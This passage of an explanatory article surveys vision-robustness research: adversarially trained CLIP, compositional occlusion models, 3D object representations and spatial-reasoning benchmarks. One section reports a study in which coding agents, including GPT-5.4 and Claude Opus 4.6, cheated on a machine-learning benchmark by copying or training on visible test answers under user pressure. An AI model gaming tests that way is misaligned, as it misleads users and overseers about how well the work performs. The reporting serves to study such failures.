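| TeCoA (more robust version) | The same, then ImageNet | 74.9 | 42.5 |
| ΔCLIP, the new model | DataComp-1B | 74.8 | 60.0 |

ΔCLIP answers correctly 60.0% of the time under attack, 17.5 points more than the best earlier model, with almost the same clean accuracy. TeCoA had an advantage on this test because it had also trained on ImageNet. But ΔCLIP is larger than the other models, and it trained on a different, bigger dataset with additional machine-written captions. The comparison can't separate the effect of early adversarial training from the effects of size and data.

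The claim that robustness reduces clean accuracy only slightly also depends on the test. On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% on unaltered photographs, against 77.5% for OpenAI's CLIP. The training data may explain much of this gap, because OpenCLIP, a non-robust model trained on another public dataset, scored only 46.5%. On sketches, ΔCLIP outscored OpenAI's model, 68.3% to 61.0%.

The second defence in the title applies to LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process images. During training, Wang and colleagues altered the images to make LLaVA predict the wrong next word, and trained it to predict the right one anyway. This further improved robustness in a LLaVA built on ΔCLIP, but training collapsed when they used the original CLIP.

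### Zhou's work in medicine

Zhou was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford between her doctorate and her post at Santa Cruz. According to her web page, her group works mainly on medical AI, including models that combine images with other data and systems that give doctors trustworthy feedback. Its 3D TransUNet came second in a 2023 contest on outlining brain metastases in scans. Another project, MicroSegNet, outlines the prostate in high-resolution ultrasound images, and the team released the first public dataset of such images, from 75 patients.

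Reliability is harder to establish when a model answers medical questions in words. In *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024), Yunfei Xie, Juncheng Wu and colleagues, including Cihang Xie and Zhou, tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On average, o1 was more accurate than GPT-4, but still made up facts and performed unevenly across languages.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

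The Santa Cruz group has also moved from altered images to the behaviour of language models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), including Xie but not Zhou, looked for an efficient way to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer. The team gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave each request, with a relevant safety policy, to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. The team took the 2,368 examples that got full marks on all three and cut them to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

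Training five smaller reasoning models on the 1,000 examples raised their safety scores by an average of 40% and lowered their reasoning scores by an average of 1.1%, though a model with 7 billion parameters lost 3 points in reasoning. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. The closest counterpart to an adversarial image here is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. On a test of jailbreaks, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 53.2% to 92.8%. Safety scores of this kind rise whenever a model refuses a harmful request, so they don't measure whether it has also begun to refuse harmless ones.

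*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), on which Xie and Zhou are listed last, examines a different failure, which can occur without anyone altering the input. It tests coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks in which an agent must build a machine-learning model. The agent can see the answers to a public test but not those to a private one. A simulated user looks only at the public score and keeps demanding a higher one, for up to 30 rounds. The agent can improve its model, or it can cheat by using the public answers.

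The team ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks, for a total of 1,326 runs. Agents cheated in 403 of them, and at least once on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462 without explaining the difference.) The agents mostly copied the answers or trained on them. In one run of a task that involved reading old Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on the public test and 0.00 on the private test. GPT-5.4 cheated in 97.1% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 64.7%, according to Chen and colleagues' project page, while Llama 3.3 70B never did.

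More capable agents cheated more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. GPT-5.4, one of the tested agents, also judged which runs involved cheating. It agreed with human judges on 92.1% of a sample. Of its 17 errors, 15 were missed cheating, so the true total may be higher. Newer models have since replaced all the leading agents in the study, and the rates may not carry over to them.

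This resembles the problem Yuille and Liu saw in computer vision, where a high score on a fixed test set can hide poor performance elsewhere, except that these agents could see the answers. Pressure from the user made the agents cheat sooner, up to a point. The first cheating came on average in round 20 with a mild user, round 4 with an insistent one and round 12 with an abusive one. A plain instruction not to use the public answers reduced the share of runs with cheating from 100% to 8.3%. Each of these settings had only 12 runs, so 8.3% is a single run.

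## Adam Kortylewski and compositional models for hidden or unfamiliar objects

Adam Kortylewski worked on occlusion before he joined Yuille's laboratory as a postdoc. His doctoral thesis, completed at the University of Basel in 2017, was about recognising shoe prints for forensic work and included a way to model whatever covers part of a pattern. At Johns Hopkins he combined this method with an earlier finding by the laboratory about the internals of deep networks.

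### Visual concepts and voting

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, ran photographs of vehicles through VGG-16, a deep network trained on ImageNet, and recorded the features in one of its middle layers. These features form a list of numbers for each position in the image, and the team used a clustering algorithm to group similar lists. VGG-16 had not been trained to identify parts such as wheels or windows, but the image patches in a group usually looked alike and showed the same part of a vehicle. The team called these groups visual concepts. They found about 200 for cars, for which people had labelled 39 parts. Most concepts matched between one and four parts, and many of the rest matched backgrounds such as sky.

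The team then used the concepts to find parts of vehicles that were partly hidden. Each concept casts a vote for a part, such as a front window, at a given position:

Score = Σᵥ max(0, Voteᵥ)

A vote is large when the concept's features are much more common near that part than elsewhere, and when the concept lies in its usual place relative to the part. The formula replaces negative votes with zero, so if a lamp post hides a car's wheel, the missing wheel can't count against the window above it.

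Wang and colleagues trained this method and Faster R-CNN on unobstructed vehicles, then pasted other objects over the test vehicles. With 20–40% of the vehicle hidden, voting had an average precision of 38.0%, against 35.0% for Faster R-CNN. With 60–80% hidden, the scores were 20.1% and 18.0%. Faster R-CNN was better on unobstructed vehicles, by 55.5% to 53.1%. These figures are averages across vehicle types, and the results for individual types varied widely. At the heaviest level of occlusion, voting scored 54.3% on bicycles, against 37.4% for Faster R-CNN, but only 9.5% on buses, against 18.2%.

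Wang, Xie and colleagues had introduced the voting method a few months earlier, in *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (2017). Its successor, *DeepVoting* (2017), made the voting a layer of the network, with filters wide enough for a concept to count as evidence for a part some distance away.

### CompositionalNets

These methods detect parts but don't classify the whole object. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He and colleagues replaced VGG-16's final layers, which choose the category, with a generative model of parts. The model describes how an object produces features rather than pixels, so it is much easier to build than the full generative models Yuille favours. The team called the result a CompositionalNet.

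The deep network first turns the photograph into a grid of features, with a vector fₚ at each position p. The program compares each vector with a dictionary of part types, which it builds by clustering, much as before. For each category it also learns maps of which parts tend to appear where, such as tyres near the bottom of a car. A car looks different from the front and from the side, so each category has four maps, and the program uses the one that fits best.

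Anything might stand in front of the car, so the program also needs a description of occluders. Kortylewski and colleagues learned five occluder models from photographs that contained none of the target objects. These models have no spatial layout and only describe which features are common in ordinary scenes. The likelihood of the whole grid F is

p(F) = ∏ₚ [p(fₚ | object)(1 − π)]^(1−zₚ) × [p(fₚ | occluder) π]^(zₚ)

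Here zₚ is 1 if something hides the object at position p and 0 if not, and π is a fixed prior probability of occlusion. The program sets each zₚ to whichever value fits better.

An invented example with four positions shows why this helps. Suppose the true category, a car, scores 0.8 at three positions but 0.01 at the third, where a bush hides it. A rival category, a bus, scores a mediocre 0.3 everywhere. Without an occluder model, and ignoring π, the bus wins:

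car: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0051
bus: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

Now let an occluder that scores 0.1 account for any position. It replaces the car's 0.01 but none of the bus's scores, which are all higher than 0.1:

car: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0512
bus: 0.0081

The car now wins easily. (Kortylewski and colleagues describe adding the larger of the two scores at each position instead of multiplying. A sum is less sensitive to one bad position, so the car would win this example even without the occluder model.) The values of zₚ also show where the occluder is, although the training labels give only the object's category.

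The table gives the percentage of vehicles that each network classified correctly in real photographs from COCO. The last two rows give the results when the team also pasted occluders onto the training images.

| Network | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| CompositionalNet | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| VGG-16, with pasted occluders | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
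| CompositionalNet, with pasted occluders | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |

Without pasted occluders, the CompositionalNet's lead grows from 0.3 points on unobstructed vehicles to 23.3 points on the most heavily hidden ones. An earlier compositional model gained robustness but lost accuracy on unobstructed vehicles, scoring 92.1% against 99.2% for VGG-16 on another test. The new design eliminated that loss.

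The last two rows are less favourable to Yuille's argument. Extra training images removed most of the compositional model's lead, leaving 9.6 points at the heaviest level and 1.9 points at the level below. The heaviest level contains only 73 photographs, so the lead there amounts to seven pictures.

In a longer journal article with the same main title, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) also reported large gains with two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, and extended the method to detecting objects in a scene. They modelled an object separately from its surroundings, which lets a researcher control how much the context affects the result. This directly addresses the complaint that deep networks rely too heavily on context.

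### Into three dimensions

A CompositionalNet stores a few flat maps for each category and cannot compute how an object looks from angles between those the maps cover. Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, replaced the maps with a three-dimensional mesh that has a feature vector at each corner. NeMo estimates an object's pose, meaning its orientation relative to the camera. It turns the mesh to a trial pose, computes the features a camera would see, and compares them with the features of the photograph. It starts from the best of 144 poses and refines it in small steps. Training makes the features at different points distinct, so that a front tyre doesn't match a back tyre. An occluder model again handles hidden regions.

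The team tested NeMo on PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of 12 kinds of man-made object with labelled poses. A version that used plain boxes instead of detailed meshes came within 30 degrees of the true pose on 86.7% of unobstructed objects, slightly below the 89.4% for StarMap, an established method. With 60–80% of the object hidden, it scored 47.1% and StarMap 22.9%, but an ordinary ResNet-50 trained separately for each category came much closer, at 43.1%. NeMo's lead over ResNet-50 was larger with a limit of 10 degrees, at 17.8% against 9.9%.

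The boxes did better than the detailed meshes at every level of occlusion. With the 30-degree limit, the meshes scored 84.1% on unobstructed objects and 41.3% on the most heavily occluded ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that simplifying the meshes had removed important parts of some objects. They also trained the systems only on front and rear views and tested them on side views as well. NeMo performed much better on the new views than the ordinary networks did. This is close to what Yuille and Liu asked for after the sofa test, a system that doesn't need training images from every side.

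Bingchen Zhao, Kortylewski, Yuille and others built a broader test in 2022, called OOD-CV. It contains real photographs of ten kinds of object that are unusual in one of five ways: pose, shape, context, texture or weather. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, used it to test a system that names objects as well as estimating their pose. NOVUM represents each category as about 1,100 small, soft-edged blobs on the surface of a box, each with its own feature vector. To name an object, it matches the photograph's features to the blobs and to a set of background features:

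S = Σᵢ max( maxₖ fᵢ·Cₖ , maxₙ fᵢ·βₙ )

S is the score for a category, fᵢ is the feature at position i, Cₖ are the features of the category's blobs and βₙ those of the background. The program chooses the category with the highest score. This step ignores where the blobs are, so it takes only about a hundredth of a second per image. The program uses the geometry during training to determine which feature belongs to which point on the object. When the team gave each category a single feature instead, accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects fell from 59.2% to 44.0%.

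*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) made the system easier to inspect. Its version, CAVE, clusters each category's blob features into a much smaller set of concepts, so a person can see which parts of an object led to the answer. Kortylewski was one of the two senior authors, and Yuille was not involved. According to CISPA's *Research Group Kortylewski*, the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning*.

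The first four rows of the table come from Jesslen and colleagues, and the last two from Pham and colleagues. All figures are percentages of correct answers. The occlusion test is harder than the one used for CompositionalNets because it includes objects other than vehicles and covers part of the background.

| System | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3 | 93.8 | 77.8 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
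| Swin-T, a transformer | 99.4 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 46.2 | 64.2 |
| ConvNeXt, a convolutional network | 99.4 | 95.3 | 81.3 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| NOVUM | 99.5 | 97.2 | 88.3 | 59.2 | 85.2 |
| CAVE | 99.4 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 54.7 | 81.4 |
| LF-CBM | 98.4 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 40.9 | 83.6 |

LF-CBM, an explainable system that uses concepts suggested by a language model, narrowly beat CAVE on OOD-CV but did much worse under occlusion. CAVE beat all the other explainable systems at every level of occlusion. Pham and colleagues compared CAVE's accuracy only with that of other explainable systems. It scores below NOVUM in every column, so using readable concepts appears to reduce accuracy somewhat.

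NOVUM's 21-point lead over Swin-T on OOD-CV is the most striking result here, but it may be partly due to how the ordinary networks were trained. Pham and colleagues tested explainable systems, nearly all built on ResNet-50, that scored between 63.1% and 83.6% on OOD-CV, whereas Jesslen and colleagues reported 51.4% for ResNet-50 itself. NOVUM also had almost no advantage in estimating pose on OOD-CV, coming within 30 degrees in 52.9% of cases, compared with 51.8% for ResNet-50.

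Kortylewski has been a tenure-track faculty member at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, since November 2025. He came from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the University of Freiburg. An Emmy Noether grant, backed by the German government, funds his group until 2028. He told Koltermann (2026), in *Our New Faculty*, that his group's daily work shows "how far AI still is from human-level visual intelligence". He wants to know how visual models fail, how people can manipulate them and how to make them more reliable. His new laboratory studies how generating images relates to understanding them, a question close to Yuille's view of vision as computer graphics run backwards.

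### Few categories and costly labels

The 3D systems have worked well on 10 or 12 kinds of object, most of them rigid and man-made. A box approximates the shape of a bus reasonably well, but not that of a cat, which can curl up, stretch or sit. Jesslen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed shape poorly represents categories whose members vary a lot. There is some evidence that the approach works more widely. NeMo beat StarMap on 14 of 18 further categories, including beds, guitars and wheelchairs, though it did worse on pens and slippers. Kortylewski and colleagues also reported promising results for CompositionalNets on non-vehicle objects from ImageNet. These tests still cover far fewer kinds of object than a vision-language model can name.

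Labels are the other obstacle, because NeMo, NOVUM and CAVE need each training object's pose, which takes far longer to mark than the category names that are all a CompositionalNet needs. Pham and colleagues suggest that existing pose-estimation programs could supply these labels. That would reduce the labeling work, but a program that misjudges unusual poses would mislabel the images where robustness matters most. Yuille and Liu had complained that researchers avoid tasks that are slow to label, and slow labeling now limits the solution they prefer.

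### Larger models and 3DSRBench

A large enough network with enough data might cope with hidden objects and unusual viewing angles without any of this machinery. The occlusion tests above can't settle this, because they compare compositional systems with networks of modest size. The largest network whose size Jesslen and colleagues report has 86 million parameters.

*3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from Yuille's laboratory, tests a related ability in large vision-language models, using 2,772 questions about the positions and orientations of things in images. One question is whether a floor lamp would be to the left or right of a person standing at an armchair and facing the same way as the chair. The test presents each question several times with the answers in a different order, and a model must get it right every time. Guessing once per question and keeping that answer would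 score 45.8%. People scored 95.7%, the best system, a specialised model called SpatialReasoner, scored 60.3%, and GPT-4o scored 44.2%.

Part of the benchmark repeats the sofa test in a modern form. It shows the same computer-generated room from a normal standing position and from an unusual one, such as near the floor or with the camera tilted, and asks the same question. All ten models that the team tested did worse from the unusual position. GPT-4o fell from 51.2% to 44.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59.9% to 49.5%. (Ma and colleagues give the second fall as 32.2% of the original score, but their own figures make it 17%.)

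They concluded that scaling brings "diminishing returns" for this kind of reasoning and that models need explicit 3D representations. Their results on scaling were mixed. Larger language models did better within two families of open models, and the team's main objection to scaling was that models with over 70 billion parameters are too big for most robots.

Later scores have weakened the claim of diminishing returns. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 60.3% on 3DSRBench and Gemini 3 Pro 68.9%. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports 68.2% for GPT-5, so differences in testing procedure can move a score by eight points. Even the lower figure puts GPT-5 16 points above GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro still had trouble identifying which side of an object faces the camera (48.4% correct) or another object (35.3%), where guessing would give 25%.

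Other benchmarks from 2026 show the same unevenness in newer models. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 87.8% on a range of spatial tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0%. The widest gap between people and the best model was 51 points, on imagining a scene from another perspective. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 71.8% of 500 spatial questions correctly. It got 97.6% of the height questions right but only 27.4% of the distance questions. The much older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% overall, so a newer model isn't always better at these questions.

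Researchers have also compared general models directly with specialist ones. *Enhancing MLLM Spatial Understanding via Active 3D Scene Exploration for Multi-Perspective Reasoning* (2026) found that the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the best specialist on 3DSRBench, 65.1% to 58.4%. The paper's own method, which lets a general model explore a 3D version of the scene without further training, did better than both. In *Disentangling 3D Modeling from Spatial Reasoning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters that first reconstructs the scene in 3D scored 67.6%, 3.8 points above the best earlier specialist. That was also close to Gemini 3 Pro's result, though this comparison is rough because the procedures differed.

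This evidence gives mixed support to the prediction that Yuille and Liu made between 2018 and 2020. General-purpose models have improved quickly on questions that the laboratory thought would need a new approach, which counts against the view that scale had little more to offer. They remain furthest behind people when a task depends on viewpoint, as the prediction would suggest. But Yuille and Liu wrote mostly about recognition, and a model that can't say what lies to the left of an armchair may still recognise the armchair from any angle, so these scores test their argument only indirectly. The scores do suggest that explicit 3D structure is useful, even if it isn't strictly necessary, because it lets a small model do work that otherwise takes a very large one.
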